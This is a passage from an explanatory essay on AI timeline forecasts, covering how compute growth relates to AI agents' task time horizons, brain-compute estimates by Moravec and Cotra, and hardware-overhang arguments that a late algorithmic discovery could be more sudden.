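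They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. In this scenario, AI agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Agents that succeed 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

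Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If that relationship held but budgets stayed flat, compute would grow only as fast as chips' price-performance, 49% a year, and the time horizon would double about every 21 months instead of every seven.

Two families of open models gave the theory some support. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while compute varies, and the time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both. The rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model changed little, and halving compute growth still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%.

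The model assumes that experiments drive algorithmic progress, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also rules out an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. It requires the time horizon to have grown at a constant rate, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that growth sped up around 2024. The predicted slowdown had not begun by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI compute tripled that year and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold.

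### What has happened since the hardware arrived

The hardware forecasts have been largely accurate. By 2022, within the decade Moravec predicted, a gaming card nearly matched his estimate of the brain's computing power and the H100 matched the central estimate, though memory lagged behind.

Training GPT-4 took about 20 human lifetimes of compute on the central estimate, and GPT-4.5 took hundreds, but neither model was human-level AI. This is strong evidence against the idea that one lifetime of compute is enough with the methods researchers already had. It fits Cotra's guess that machines would need around 1,000 times as much compute as a person, at least if language models are the route to human-level AI.

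It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes, who expects a different algorithm to need less than one lifetime. It also does little to refute the premise that software follows within two decades of cheap hardware. If the hardware became cheap in 2022, those two decades end in 2042, and at the table's rate of 3.4% a year, there was an 87% chance that the software would not appear in the first four years. Companies also don't seem to have carried out the search the argument describes, though the largest can afford many brain-scale runs.

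The argument would be most clearly confirmed if a small group found a new method after many affordable runs. If companies instead reach human-level AI before 2042 by enlarging language models, the date will fit the forecast, but the scaling argument will have been right about the cause. If thousands of laboratories have made many affordable runs by the 2040s without finding a new method, the software premise will be seriously in doubt.

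### Why a late discovery could be more sudden

Shulman and Sandberg also concluded that if researchers find the right algorithm as soon as the hardware can run it, the first human-level AI will take up most of the computing its developers can afford. They will then be able to make more copies only as fast as they get more hardware. If the algorithm comes decades later, the hardware overhang will let them run many copies, or much faster ones, at once. *Why early singularities are softer* concludes that it is hard to argue consistently for a transition that is both late and gradual.

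If the computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year, each decade of delay would let the same budget run about 54 times as many copies. There may already be a large overhang. At 40% of peak speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do the arithmetic of about 680,000 brains. But if each copy had to store 100 terabytes of its own, the fleet's memory would hold fewer than 1,400 copies. Copies that shared most of their knowledge would need much less memory.

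Cannell's calculation suggests that even an early discovery could come with an overhang if researchers make it by trial and error. He pointed out that a laboratory that spread a million lifetimes over five years would finish with enough hardware for about a million AIs. A search of many affordable runs needs much more hardware than any single run, and all of it becomes available when one run succeeds.

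Sandberg thought a late and sudden breakthrough would be dangerous because it would leave little time to make the AI safe and strongly reward whoever moved first. He considered slowing hardware progress, but doubted that anyone would want to. Preparing for such a breakthrough would also be hard, because after decades of disappointing results few people would expect the next experiment to work.
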